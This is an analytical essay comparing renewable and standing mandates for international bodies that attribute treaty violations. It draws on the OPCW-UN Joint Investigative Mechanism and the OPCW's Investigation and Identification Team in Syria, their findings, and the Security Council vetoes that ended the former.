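# Standing and renewable mandates for investigating who broke a treaty

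## Who may name a treaty violator, and for how long

Two international bodies have had the job of naming who used chemical weapons in the Syrian civil war. The UN Security Council created the first, the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM), in August 2015 for one year with the option of extension. It closed in November 2017 after Russia vetoed a further extension. The second, the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), works under a June 2018 decision that has no end date. It published its fifth report, on a chlorine attack in October 2016, in January 2026.

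Inquiries of this kind, called attribution investigations, name who committed a violation as well as establishing that one occurred. To conduct them, a body needs a mandate, the legal authority that sets what it may investigate, where and for how long. The treaty at issue in Syria was the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, which bans developing, producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons. It has 193 states parties, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, and Syria joined in 2013. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements the treaty. The JIM belonged jointly to the OPCW and the UN, while the IIT belongs to the OPCW alone. Both were set up to name those responsible for attacks in the same war, but the JIM needed a new vote to continue its work and the IIT does not.

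### From a confirmed attack to a penalty

Fact-finding establishes that a violation occurred. Attribution identifies who committed it. Enforcement means deciding what to do about it, which may be a demand, a penalty, a referral to another body, or nothing. Different institutions can hold these powers, as they do in the chemical weapons regime. The case of a sarin attack on Ltamenah, a village in Syria's Hama province, on 30 March 2017 went through all three stages.

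The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission (FFM), which establishes whether anyone used chemical weapons in Syria, confirmed the attack. It had no mandate to reach conclusions about responsibility, as the UN Security Council had recognised in the preamble to *Resolution 2235* (2015), which set up the JIM. More than a year after the attack, OPCW members noted in their June 2018 decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, that the FFM had identified chemical weapons use at Ltamenah on 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 and that nobody had yet identified the perpetrators. Arab News' *Syrian air force behind chemical attacks, investigation team finds* reports that officials in Damascus and Moscow repeatedly denied that Syria used chemical weapons and said that insurgents staged attacks to implicate Syrian forces. The FFM had no authority to contradict them.

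The FFM had reported the place and date of the attack, and the IIT's first report, in April 2020, identified the aircraft, unit and airfield involved. According to the finding, as reproduced in Al-Bab (2020), a Syrian air force Su-22 from the 50th Brigade of the 22nd Air Division took off from Shayrat airbase and dropped an M4000 bomb filled with sarin on the south of Ltamenah at about six in the morning. The sarin affected at least 60 people.

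Even then the IIT did not rule that Syria had broken the Convention. As the OPCW (2026) explained in the team's fifth report, the IIT can neither assign individual criminal responsibility nor make final findings of non-compliance. It links conduct to a person, a unit or a government on "reasonable grounds", the standard that international commissions of inquiry commonly use. Others decide whether the conduct was unlawful and who is liable for it. "Naming the violator" is therefore slightly loose shorthand, because the IIT identifies who used chemical weapons and leaves the OPCW's member states to decide whether that use puts a government in breach.

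Those states also decide on consequences. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII*, the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 elected members, considers cases of non-compliance, consults the state involved and can ask it to put matters right by a set date. If the Council wants further action, it can take the case to the Conference, where every member has a seat. In grave and urgent cases it must go directly to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. On 21 April 2021 the states parties suspended some of Syria's membership rights, including its vote. Al-jnaidi (2026), in *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تعيد لسوريا كامل حقوقها وامتيازاتها*, traces the suspension to the OPCW's findings on Ltamenah and on a 2018 attack at Saraqib. No member had been sanctioned this way before, according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).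 The OPCW could not have expelled Syria, because the Convention forbids depriving a state party of its membership.

In July 2026, nineteen months after President Bashar al-Assad fled the country, the Executive Council reversed the sanction and restored Syria's rights. The OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances", as quoted in The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026). Restoring the vote did not require anyone to revise the finding about the Su-22. Enforcement is a political choice that states can revisit when a government changes, without changing their conclusions about who was responsible for a past event.

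OPCW members also instructed the organisation's staff to preserve their information and pass it to the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism, a UN body that prepares files for criminal proceedings over crimes in Syria. The IIT therefore compiles its records in a form that prosecutors can use later.

Attribution took three years in the Ltamenah case, and the penalty took one more. Part of the delay came from a gap in authority. The JIM could investigate only incidents in which the FFM had found use or likely use of chemical weapons. By the time the FFM reported, in June 2018, that chlorine and sarin had very likely been used as weapons at Ltamenah on 24 and 25 March 2017, the JIM had been closed for seven months. Sanders-Zakre (2018) noted in *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* that confirmed attacks in Syria had gone without attribution since the JIM's collapse, which Ahmet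 Üzümcü, then the OPCW's Director-General, called a "major gap". Later in June 2018, member states gave the OPCW a mandate to attribute attacks, but the IIT did not begin work until June 2019.

### Who votes, and who can block

The Security Council has fifteen members. Five of them (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and any one of these can veto a substantive resolution by voting against it. A resolution also needs nine votes in favour. The main draft to extend the JIM in November 2017 received eleven (Sanders-Zakre, 2017, *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*), but failed solely because Russia voted against it.

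The Council's advantage over a treaty organisation is that it can bind states whether or not they have joined the treaty. In Resolution 2235, which it adopted unanimously, the Council stressed that all parties in Syria had to cooperate with the JIM. They had to give it full access to the places, people and materials it considered relevant, where it had reasonable grounds.

No state has a veto in the OPCW. Each state party has one vote in the Conference, the organization's principal organ, which normally meets once a year. Members try to decide matters of substance by consensus. If they fail, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours and keeps trying, after which a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting decides. If all 193 states voted, a proposal would need 129 votes, so 65 opponents could block it. The count excludes states that abstain or are absent.

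The Executive Council is smaller than the Conference, and its voting rule is stricter. The Conference elects the Council's 41 members for two-year terms, with a fixed number of seats for each region and weight given to countries with large chemical industries. Decisions of substance need two thirds of all members, or 28 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Fourteen states can therefore block a measure just by declining to support it.

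The Secretariat is the permanent staff, and both the FFM and the IIT work within it. It carries out the inspections and other checks the Convention provides for, and must tell the Executive Council about any doubts over a state's compliance that it cannot resolve with that state. Its staff may not seek or accept instructions from any government. The Conference appoints the Secretariat's head, the Director-General, on the Executive Council's recommendation, for a four-year term that can be renewed once. Sabrina Dallafior, a Swiss diplomat, took the post in July 2026.

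The OPCW separates the staff who investigate from the governments that judge, although those governments choose the head of the staff and adopt the budget.

### Three forms of mandate

A renewable mandate ends on a set date unless a political body votes to extend it. The Security Council gave the JIM this kind of mandate, establishing it "for a period of one year" with a possible extension if the Council thought that necessary.

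An open-ended mandate has no end date and comes from a decision by a treaty's members or another political body. The IIT's mandate is in the tenth paragraph of the June 2018 decision, in which the Conference told the Secretariat to set up arrangements to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The members set no end date or renewal schedule. They asked for regular reports to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, but the work does not depend on either of them approving the reports.

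Only an amendment can remove a mandate written into a treaty. The Secretariat's ordinary verification work has this kind of mandate. Article VIII charges the Secretariat with carrying out the Convention's verification measures, so member states do not vote each year on whether inspections should continue.

Open-ended and treaty-text mandates are both standing mandates, since they continue without renewal.

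| | Renewable mandate | Open-ended mandate | Treaty-text mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | JIM, 2015 to 2017 | IIT, since 2018 | The OPCW Secretariat's ordinary verification work |
| Who creates it | A political body, such as the Security Council | The treaty's members by a vote, or another political body | The states that negotiate and ratify the treaty, or that later amend it |
| What keeps it going | A new vote before each end date | The original decision, with no further vote | The treaty, for as long as it is in force |
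| Who can end it | Any state or group of states able to block an extension | A majority large enough to adopt a new decision (two thirds of those voting in the OPCW's Conference) | The parties, by amending the treaty |
| What happens if states cannot agree | The mandate lapses | The mandate continues | The mandate continues |

The last row gives the default outcome for a mandate if the states cannot agree. This matters most in attribution, because an investigation that names a government gives that government and its allies a reason to withhold agreement. They can end a renewable mandate by blocking one renewal vote, but they would have to win a vote to end a standing mandate.

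The veto can either end an investigation or protect it, depending on whether the mandate expires by default. Because the JIM's mandate had an end date, Russia could close it by vetoing its renewal. Had the Council left out the date in 2015, closing the JIM would have required a new resolution with nine votes in favour, and France, the United Kingdom or the United States could have vetoed it to keep the investigation open. Russia might not have accepted an open-ended mandate in 2015, however, and a large part of the case for expiry dates is that temporary mandates are easier to agree on.

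The OPCW's two-thirds rule works in a similar way. The 2018 decision that created the IIT passed by 82 votes to 24. Repealing it would also take two thirds of the votes cast in the Conference, so a little over one third is enough to keep it. The original 82 supporters could block repeal on their own even if every other member voted for it.

These numbers make the IIT look permanent, but its legal basis is weaker than the inspectorate's. It was created by a vote of treaty members rather than by an article of the Convention, so a later Conference could undo the decision by the same majority that adopted it, without amending the treaty. Opponents can also dispute whether the vote was valid. Russia's UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, argued in June 2018 that only an agreement within the Security Council could legitimately restore an attribution body. An express clause in the founding treaty would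 leave much less room for that argument, since every party would have accepted the power on joining. The choice is therefore among a temporary body, a standing body created by a vote of members, and a body whose mandate is written into the treaty. Neither the JIM nor the IIT is an example of the third.

A mandate can also be limited by place. The IIT has no end date, but it may investigate only attacks in Syria. In November 2026 the United Kingdom told the Conference that Russian forces were using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* called for "independent OPCW identification of those responsible". The 2018 decision already allows the Director-General to provide technical expertise to a state that asks for help identifying who carried out an attack on its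 own territory. Ukraine has published its own national report, and the United Kingdom said that the Secretariat had found that the report's methodology met OPCW standards. Member states would have to extend the mandate by a further decision for the OPCW to name the user on its own authority, as the IIT does in Syria.

Proposals for an international agreement limiting AI development or use raise the same choice, because any body set up to verify compliance may one day have to say which member broke the rules. No such treaty is yet in force, so its drafters can still choose any of the three forms, including a clause in the founding text. For the OPCW's members in 2018, adding such a clause would have meant amending a treaty that was already two decades old.

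## The Joint Investigative Mechanism, 2015 to 2017

### How the Council set it up

All members of the Security Council, including Russia, voted to create the JIM on 7 August 2015, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution 2235 (2015)* (2015). The JIM was to identify, "to the greatest extent feasible", any person, group or government that had carried out, organised, sponsored or otherwise taken part in a chemical attack in Syria. It had much less freedom in choosing incidents than in naming those responsible, because it had to wait for the FFM's findings. The Council instructed it to pass any evidence it found about other incidents to the FFM and the Secretary-General.

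The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) spent only about five months of its one-year term investigating individual cases. According to its *Third report* (2016), the mandate began on 24 September 2015, but recruiting staff and setting up offices took until 13 November. The JIM then collected information and chose its cases until the end of February, began investigating them one by one on 1 March 2016, and delivered its findings that August.

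A three-member leadership panel made the decisions. Virginia Gamba of Argentina was its first head, Adrian Neritani of Albania was responsible for political matters, and Eberhard Schanze of Germany was responsible for the investigation. By October 2017 Edmond Mulet, a UN Assistant Secretary-General, had taken over from Gamba, and Judy Cheng-Hopkins and Stefan Mogl had replaced the two deputies. The investigators worked in The Hague, the political and planning staff in New York, and a liaison officer in Damascus.

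Nobody had run an inquiry like this before, so the panel wrote its own rules of evidence. It reached its conclusions by consensus and graded the evidence on three levels. "Overwhelming" evidence was highly convincing, "substantial" evidence was very solid, and "sufficient" evidence was credible and reliable enough to find that a party had been involved. If the evidence in a case fell below the lowest level, the panel reported that it could not reach a conclusion.

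The Council had ordered all parties in Syria to cooperate, but the JIM could not compel anyone to hand over a document or give an interview. It asked 28 governments for information and received case-specific material from 14. Fighting kept its investigators away from the sites, so they worked from more than 8,500 pages of documents, more than 450 videos and transcripts of over 200 interviews. The JIM also hired four forensic and defence institutes to check images and munitions. It took the FFM's material "as is", without re-examining the FFM's sources or methods, so any weakness in how the FFM had obtained a sample or a statement carried over into the JIM's work.

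### Eleven cases, six attributions

The JIM selected nine incidents from 2014 and 2015 for its first round and added two in 2017. It named a perpetrator in six of the eleven. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counts four attributions to the Syrian government and two to a non-state actor, Islamic State in Iraq and the Levant (ISIL).

| Incident | Chemical, confirmed or alleged | Who the JIM held responsible |
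|---|---|---|
| Kafr Zita, 11 April 2014 | Chlorine | No conclusion |
| Kafr Zita, 18 April 2014 | Chlorine | No conclusion |
| Talmenes, 21 April 2014 | Chlorine | Syrian armed forces |
| Al-Tamanah, 29–30 April 2014 | Chlorine | No conclusion |
| Al-Tamanah, 25–26 May 2014 | Chlorine | No conclusion |
| Qmenas, 16 March 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian armed forces |
| Sarmin, 16 March 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian armed forces |
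| Binnish, 24 March 2015 | Chlorine | No conclusion |
| Marea, 21 August 2015 | Sulfur mustard | ISIL |
| Umm Hawsh, 15–16 September 2016 | Sulfur mustard | ISIL |
| Khan Shaykhun, 4 April 2017 | Sarin | Syrian government |

In the chlorine cases, attribution depended on how the chemical was delivered. Every party in Syria could get chlorine, a common disinfectant, and it leaves little or no trace in the body. The alleged weapon was a barrel bomb, an improvised device that experts put at 350 to 400 kilograms, and the JIM believed that only a helicopter could drop one. The government said it had left fifteen helicopters behind when it lost Taftanaz airbase, nine of them in working order, so rebels could conceivably have flown them. The JIM found no evidence that they had done so at the relevant times and places, and thought it very unlikely that a rebel aircraft could operate in western Syria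 without Syrian air defences detecting or destroying it.

At Sarmin, a device fell through the ventilation shaft of a house and released a gas with the characteristics of chlorine, and all six people inside died. The damage was consistent with an object falling from a great height rather than an explosion. The government told the JIM that its forces had flown no missions that day but supplied no evidence. Other sources confirmed the helicopter flights that witnesses had described. At Talmenes, the government blamed a rebel projectile fired from the ground, but the damage to the building did not match that explanation.

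The panel also reasoned by elimination about the attack on Marea. Witnesses and other sources described about fifty artillery shells, several filled with sulfur mustard, a blister agent, arriving from the east or south-east. ISIL held that ground and was advancing on the town. The panel concluded that only ISIL had the ability, motive and means to carry out the attack.

In August 2016 the panel could name the perpetrator only at Talmenes, Sarmin and Marea. It recommended more work on Qmenas, Binnish and the second Kafr Zita incident. At Qmenas it had established that a Syrian helicopter dropped a device, but not whether the device held chlorine or ordinary explosives. Its fourth report, delivered in October, blamed Syrian forces for Qmenas and left the other two cases undecided, according to The Peninsula.

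The undecided cases are relevant to the charge that the JIM had prejudged the Syrian government. Its investigators found that some impact sites had been altered and that munition remnants from elsewhere had apparently been placed at some of them. Some of the footage submitted as proof of chemical attacks showed other places or conventional explosions. At Al-Tamanah, several witnesses said that chemical alarms had been false and that no chemicals had been used there. The JIM dropped both Al-Tamanah incidents and the first one at Kafr Zita, although all three involved allegations against the government.

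### The renewal of 2016

The JIM's first term ended in the autumn of 2016, with Council members still discussing how wide its work should be. On 31 October they extended it by almost three weeks to allow more time for discussion. In November they unanimously adopted resolution 2319, which added a year and changed little else, as the United Nations' *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2319 (2016), Security Council Extends Mandate of Mechanism* (2016) explains. The Council kept the JIM's investigations confined to Syria but encouraged it to exchange information with the UN's counter-terrorism and non-proliferation bodies.

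By then the JIM had blamed Syrian forces for three attacks. It had also told the Council that it could not reach the sites, that some of its material lacked a chain of custody (a record of who had held an item since its collection), and that much of its information was second- or third-hand. Russia still voted to renew the mandate, so neither a finding against its ally nor the weaknesses in method was enough on its own to make Russia end the investigation.

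Even this renewal did damage because it came late. The British ambassador, Matthew Rycroft, later recalled that the staff had left and the JIM could not operate for some months. Uruguay's Elbio Rosselli put the gap at six months. It is harder to judge how many findings were lost because of the gap. The FFM's report on Umm Hawsh, the first of the two cases the JIM decided in its second term, did not go to the Council until 4 May 2017, and the JIM opened its own inquiry three weeks later.

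### Umm Hawsh and Khan Shaykhun

The JIM delivered both findings of its second term in its *Seventh report* (26 October 2017). One concerned an incident the Syrian government had reported at Umm Hawsh, a village north-east of Aleppo where two women suffered mustard burns. The mortar shells had a range of one to two kilometres, so only ISIL and the Syrian Democratic Forces, the Kurdish-led militia holding the village, were close enough to have fired them. The shells had most likely come from the east or south-east, ISIL was dug in to the east, and ISIL had already used mustard at Marea. The panel said it was confident that ISIL was responsible.

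Khan Shaykhun was the gravest case the JIM handled. Mulet told the Council that sarin, a nerve agent, had killed around 100 people in the town on 4 April 2017, according to UN News' *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons* (2017). The JIM could not verify the exact toll. Its investigators drew up eight scenarios, including some proposed by governments. In one, somebody had staged the attack to incriminate Damascus. The investigators set most of the scenarios aside, and the main question became whether the sarin came from a bomb dropped by an aircraft or a device exploded on the ground. Either would have released the sarin from the same crater in a road.

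The crater does not appear in satellite images from 3 April. Experts judged that a heavy object travelling at high speed had most likely made it, and that the metal inside came from a thin-walled munition 300 to 500 millimetres across, probably an aerial bomb. A ground explosion would have done more damage to the surroundings, and no witness reported anyone planting a device. However, the experts could not completely rule out a ground explosion, and one witness described waking to explosions at about seven o'clock with no aircraft overhead.

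The JIM relied on flight information and chemistry to connect the bomb with the Syrian government. France and the United States had published information placing a Syrian Su-22 from Shayrat airbase over Khan Shaykhun at 6:37 and 6:46 that morning. Syrian logbooks showed missions at the right time, but against targets about 8 and 18 kilometres away, and a pilot told the investigators that he had come no closer to the town than seven to nine kilometres. A weapons expert advised that a bomb released from that distance could still hit the town, depending on speed and altitude. In April the Syrian government had announced that it bombed the town with conventional weapons at around midday, but an air force representative later told the JIM that no Syrian aircraft had attacked it that day.

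The chemical evidence came from a laboratory study of methylphosphonyl difluoride, an ingredient of sarin. The study concluded that this ingredient had most likely come from Syria's original stockpile. The JIM noted that this finding did not show who had released the sarin.

The JIM had found "no specific information" confirming whether or not a Su-22 from Shayrat attacked the town, so the panel inferred the attack from the crater, the aircraft nearby, the scale of the poisoning and the origin of the ingredient. It called the evidence "sufficient", the lowest of its three grades, and said it was confident that the Syrian Arab Republic was responsible. It also acknowledged irregularities in the case but did not think they called the finding into question. The finding is reasonable on this evidence, but a determined critic could still find points to dispute.

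### Five votes in twenty-five days

The JIM's second term was about to end. Its own report gave 16 November as the last day, while the Council treated midnight on the 17th as the deadline. Council members voted on the JIM's future five times.

| Date (2017) | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | Russian motion to adjourn until 7 November | 4 | 8 | 3 | Defeated |
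| 24 October | US draft for one more year | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed by Russia |
| 16 November | Revised US draft for one more year | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed by Russia |
| 16 November | Russian and Chinese draft, tabled by Bolivia | 4 | 7 | 4 | Short of the nine votes needed |
| 17 November | Japanese draft for 30 more days | 12 | 2 | 1 | Vetoed by Russia |

On 24 October, Council members disagreed over whether to vote on an extension before seeing the Khan Shaykhun report, which was due in two days. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, wanted the Council to read and discuss the report first. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism* reports his position that Russia would accept "clear, incontrovertible evidence of guilt". Rycroft replied that tying the mandate to the report was itself politicising the inquiry. The United States, which had proposed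 the draft according to UN News' *Security Council fails to extend mandate of panel*, wanted an early vote so that work would not stop as it had the year before.

A vote on 7 November would still have left ten days before the deadline, so the Russian motion did not by itself endanger the JIM. But it would have let every member decide whether to extend the JIM after learning whom its investigators blamed. Egypt's ambassador, Amr Aboulatta, later said that he had supported the October draft because it kept the extension separate from the contents of the report. After the motion failed, Russia vetoed the draft. Bolivia also voted no, explaining that it opposed the timing and not the JIM, and China and Kazakhstan abstained. Sanders-Zakre noted that Russia left open changing its position once the results were out.

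The JIM blamed Syria, and by 16 November the Council had two rival draft resolutions before it. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions* describes both. The Americans had added several passages to their October draft in response to criticism, but these left the JIM's existing findings unchanged. The new passages stressed high methodological standards and the grades of evidence that the JIM had set for itself. They also encouraged the JIM to share information with counter-terrorism bodies about attacks by non-state groups, and to tell the Council whenever it could not reach a relevant site.

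The draft resolution by Russia and China would have reopened the JIM's conclusions. In it, the Council would have regretted the lack of site visits and the gaps in the chain of custody, which might cast doubt on those conclusions, and asked the JIM to send teams to Khan Shaykhun and Shayrat. The draft welcomed Syria's "full and profound cooperation". It would also have required the JIM to gather information on chemical weapons use by non-state groups and submit an analysis every three months. Nebenzia added that the draft called for keeping the information already gathered until a thorough investigation could take place.

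Russia wanted its own draft to be voted on second, lost a procedural vote on this by three to seven, and withdrew the draft. It then vetoed the American draft. Bolivia reintroduced the Russian draft under its own name, but only Bolivia, China, Kazakhstan and Russia voted for it. The official UN summary attributes this defeat to a permanent member's negative vote, but a draft with only four votes in favour fails without a veto. Each side accused the other of bad faith. Nikki Haley, the American ambassador, complained that Russia had refused to consult on its draft. Nebenzia answered that he had met his American colleagues three times and that the draft had been available since 7 November.

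Japan made the last attempt the following evening. Its draft would have extended the JIM for 30 days and required the Secretary-General and the OPCW's Director-General to give the Council proposals within 20 days on the JIM's structure and methods, reflecting members' views. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017), Haley pointed out that some of the wording was virtually the same as Russia's own. Egypt changed its position and voted in favour, and Kazakhstan offered to mediate. Nebenzia said he had warned colleagues that he could not support a brief technical extension, and that any extension had to correct the fundamental flaws first. He vetoed the draft, and the mandate ended at midnight.

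The Japanese draft is the best test of what Russia wanted. If the aim was to reform the JIM, Russia had very little to lose from a month set aside for discussing reform, since it could have vetoed the next extension as well. Nebenzia answered that the Council should not rubber-stamp baseless accusations against Syria, which fits an objection to the JIM's finding better than an objection to its procedure.

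### Were the objections to the method sound?

Russia's criticisms may have been right whatever its motives. The JIM had not visited Khan Shaykhun or taken samples at the airbase, and it had relied on material that others had collected. Members that were not hostile to the inquiry shared some of these concerns. Egypt wanted investigators to go to the sites and collect evidence themselves, China asked the JIM to overcome the problems with visits, and Ethiopia, which voted for the American draft, doubted some of the conclusions.

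The panel conceded that visits would have been valuable but explained why it had not made them. The Nusrah Front, a group on the UN's terrorism list, controlled Khan Shaykhun, and fighting continued around it. People had disturbed the crater and later filled it with concrete. A visit could also have exposed residents who had cooperated with investigators, and the JIM had no means of protecting witnesses. The panel kept a visit under review in case conditions improved. These reasons are convincing for the autumn of 2017, when little remained to be found in the road, but the panel still had to rely on physical evidence that others had handled.

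The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) did visit Shayrat. From 8 to 10 October, a technical team with three OPCW experts checked the logbooks, interviewed personnel and set out to photograph munitions and the fittings that hold them on a Su-22. It took no samples. The JIM reasoned that the base covers about ten square kilometres, so investigators had little chance of finding traces of a single chemical bomb without knowing where to look. A negative result would indeed have meant almost nothing. But sampling would have taken little extra effort once the team was on the base, and the decision not to try gave opponents an argument that was easy to repeat.

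To address questions about custody, the JIM required independent support for each significant element of a case. Forensic institutes examined more than 250 videos and photographs from the two incidents, partly to establish whether they were genuine. The study of the sarin ingredient also helps answer these questions, because anyone who had staged the attack or planted samples would have needed sarin made with an ingredient that most likely came from the Syrian state's own stock. This makes staging much harder to believe, though not impossible.

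Haley replied that Council members found flaws only when the evidence pointed to Syria and never when it pointed to ISIL. "They want reporting, but not if it blames Syria," she told the Council. The record of the two 2017 cases largely supports her. The JIM did not visit Umm Hawsh either, and nobody had preserved that scene, yet the Russian draft asked for new teams at Khan Shaykhun and Shayrat. Nebenzia instead drew a comparison with Iraq, saying that an American representative had deliberately misled the world then. He also complained that the United States had struck a Syrian airbase after deciding in haste that Syria was guilty.

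The criticisms justified the reforms in the American and Japanese drafts, but not closing the only body that the Council had empowered to name users of chemical weapons in Syria. Bolivia was the only other member to vote against all three drafts that Russia vetoed.

### What ended with the mandate

The JIM lost its staff first. Rosselli had warned in October that they needed to know whether they would still have jobs in a month, and Nebenzia replied that sympathy for staff was not a matter for the Council. After the final veto, Ukraine's ambassador, Volodymyr Yelchenko, said that from 18 November any new effort would have to start from scratch.

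Many allegations were still pending. Sweden's ambassador, Olof Skoog, had spoken in October of 60 cases of alleged use. The panel understood that the FFM was already working on several more cases, and the OPCW had by then reported that sarin was released at Ltamenah five days before the Khan Shaykhun attack. The JIM also left a line of inquiry unfinished. A first screening of earlier sarin incidents in Syria had suggested that some of the same "marker chemicals" appeared in samples from those sites, and the panel thought this deserved further study. Such a match could have linked several attacks to one source.

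In resolution 2235, the Council required the JIM to send material on unconfirmed incidents to the FFM and the Secretary-General. It gave no instructions for the files on the eleven investigated cases if the mandate lapsed, and it named no successor to receive them. The JIM followed the UN's internal rules on archives and classified information, and had a separate agreement with the OPCW on storing and handling the material the two bodies shared. These arrangements suggest that the case files probably went to the UN's archives. They provided for keeping the records, but once the mandate ended they gave no one the authority to use those records to name a perpetrator.

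## The case for mandates that must be renewed

Although an end date let one state close the JIM while dozens of alleged attacks still awaited investigation, there are serious reasons to give an investigative body one. States may accept a temporary body when they would refuse a permanent one, and they can use the trial period to learn how it works. A renewal requirement also makes investigators answer to governments and closes bodies that have run out of work.

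### Accepting an investigator on trial

A government that accepts an investigative body takes a risk it cannot measure in advance. The investigators may enter military bases, demand documents and one day name the government itself or an ally as the violator. If the mandate is permanent, the government has to consider how badly the body might act under future leaders. A one-year mandate limits the risk to one year, after which a government that regrets its vote can decline to support renewal.

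Negotiators face this problem in many kinds of treaty. Opinio Juris' *IL/IR Symposium* (2013) describes it for "flexibility tools", the clauses that let states limit or adjust a commitment. Tools that are too easy to use encourage self-serving behaviour, but tools that are too onerous may prevent an agreement altogether. Some evidence from trade suggests that states do exchange flexibility for commitment. Baccini, Dür and Elsig, in *The Politics of Trade Agreement Design*, found that more demanding agreements also tend to be more flexible, although the link is weaker for democracies.

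The unanimous vote of August 2015 fits this argument. Russia accepted a body that could name its ally as responsible, on a one-year term, and agreed to renew it a year later. Even in November 2017, Vassily Nebenzia reminded the Council that Russia had supported the JIM's creation, according to the United Nations record of the debate. But the Council voted on a text with an end date, and it is unknown how Russia would have voted on one without it. Russia also had other protection. The JIM depended on the FFM for its cases and could not punish anyone, and any sanctions needed a further Council vote, which Russia could veto. Uruguay's representative recalled in the same debate that the Council had been unable that February to sanction the users of chemical weapons. Russia may have voted for the JIM because it could block any sanctions, whatever the length of the mandate.

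The OPCW's members created the IIT in 2018 without an end date, so a trial period is not always necessary. But they could outvote the 24 members who opposed it, and they did not need Russia's consent. The argument for a trial period is strongest where a body cannot exist unless particular states agree. This was true in the Security Council, and it is true in negotiations on any new treaty, because states can refuse to join.

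The comparison with trade is also imperfect, because a state that enters a reservation to a treaty frees only itself from an obligation, while an investigative mandate that expires ends for everyone, including the states that wanted it to continue. The prospect of an early end can also weaken a body from the start. In the economic model of *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, the possibility that a state will leave reduces the optimal degree of cooperation at the outset. Similarly, governments could hold back sensitive files from an inquiry that may close within the year, or specialists could decline to leave secure jobs to join it.

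States can give the body a trial period without making it expire automatically. They could agree to vote after three years and close it only if a majority wanted to. A government that insists on automatic expiry is asking for more than a trial period, because it wants to be able to end the body without winning a vote. Other states may still have to accept automatic expiry to get that government to sign.

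### Learning how an agreement works

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos formalized the argument from learning in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). In her model, the parties expect to gain from an agreement but learn only through experience how the gains will be divided between them. The more uncertain they are about this division, the more likely they are to limit the agreement's duration and plan to renegotiate it.

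In a hypothetical example, two states can run a joint project worth 10 units a year or stay apart and earn 3 units each. The terms are equally likely to split the 10 units 8 to 2 or 2 to 8, so each state expects 5 units on average in the first year. After that year, both know which state gets only 2 units, less than it would earn by staying apart.

Suppose the two states sign for ten years on fixed terms, but either can leave. The state that receives 2 units a year would do better alone, so it leaves after the first year and both go back to 3 units a year. Each can expect 5 units in the first year and 27 over the next nine, or 32 in total. Now suppose they sign for one year and then renegotiate to an even split, each losing 1 unit in the process. Each can expect 5 − 1 + 45 = 49 units, which is 17 more. If they had known at the start that the terms would split the gains evenly, a ten-year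 agreement would have given each 50 units, and a planned renegotiation would have wasted 1 unit each.

Koremenos adds that renegotiation is less attractive when there is more "noise", meaning variation in outcomes that makes it harder to learn from experience. In the example, if good luck could also have produced the 8 units, the states would learn much less about the terms from the first year and would have more reason to wait before renegotiating.

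The model is convincing for a bargain over shared gains, because the parties can repair an unfair split by changing a quota or a payment, and the project is still worth 10 units. An inquiry that names a violator offers nothing comparable to adjust. Suppose ten states set up an inquiry that is worth 1 unit a year to each of nine members, while the tenth loses 6 units once the investigators name it. The ten states together gain 3 units, but the tenth will end the inquiry if it can. The other nine could pay it 6 units to stay, which would reward it for the violation, or they could soften the finding, which would defeat the inquiry's purpose.

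Uncertainty can also favor a standing mandate. If all ten states are equally likely to be named by the investigators, then before the finding each can expect to gain 0.3 units a year (nine chances in ten of gaining 1, and one in ten of losing 6). All ten should then be willing to commit in advance and rule out a vote after the finding. In practice the chances are not equal. A government that intends to cheat knows more about its own prospects than the others do, and it may refuse to sign anything permanent. In that case, the argument from learning again supports a trial.

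The October 2017 dispute over whether to vote before or after the Khan Shaykhun report followed this pattern. In the terms of the example, Egypt wanted members to commit before they knew who the tenth state was, and Russia wanted to find out first.

Bowen, Lammert and Levkun (2025), in *Dynamics of Risky Agreements*, study a case closer to the JIM's. Their parties do not know whom an agreement favours and learn this only as disputes arise. Either can end the agreement at any moment, and does so once it is sufficiently convinced that the agreement does not favour it. The result is generally inefficient, since such agreements can last too long or end too soon. Vagueness makes them last longer because it slows the learning, while precedent can shorten them. This is awkward for an attribution body, which has to be specific. Each clear finding gives the government it names, and that government's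 allies, a better idea of what to expect from the next one.

States can still learn whether an investigative body keeps information confidential, handles samples properly and finishes on time, none of which depends on whom it names. Correcting such faults benefits all members. But a short term gives states little evidence. In two years the JIM named a perpetrator in only six cases, the Syrian government in four and ISIL in two. Those numbers are equally consistent with a biased panel and with an honest panel in a war where the government carried out more of the attacks. This ambiguity is noise in Koremenos's sense, and by her reasoning it favours a longer term.

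### Making investigators answer for their work

A finding of responsibility can lead to sanctions or help to justify military action, so someone must be able to correct investigators' mistakes. Supporters of renewal want the governments that granted the mandate to do this. A deadline also gives critics leverage. In November 2017 the sponsors of the American and Japanese drafts addressed some of the complaints about the JIM's methods because they needed Russia's vote.

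The JIM's two renewal rounds are less encouraging about what the leverage achieves, since neither produced a reform. In 2016 the Council knew of the weaknesses in the JIM's evidence but renewed its mandate with hardly any changes. In 2017 Russia vetoed the drafts that addressed the JIM's methods.

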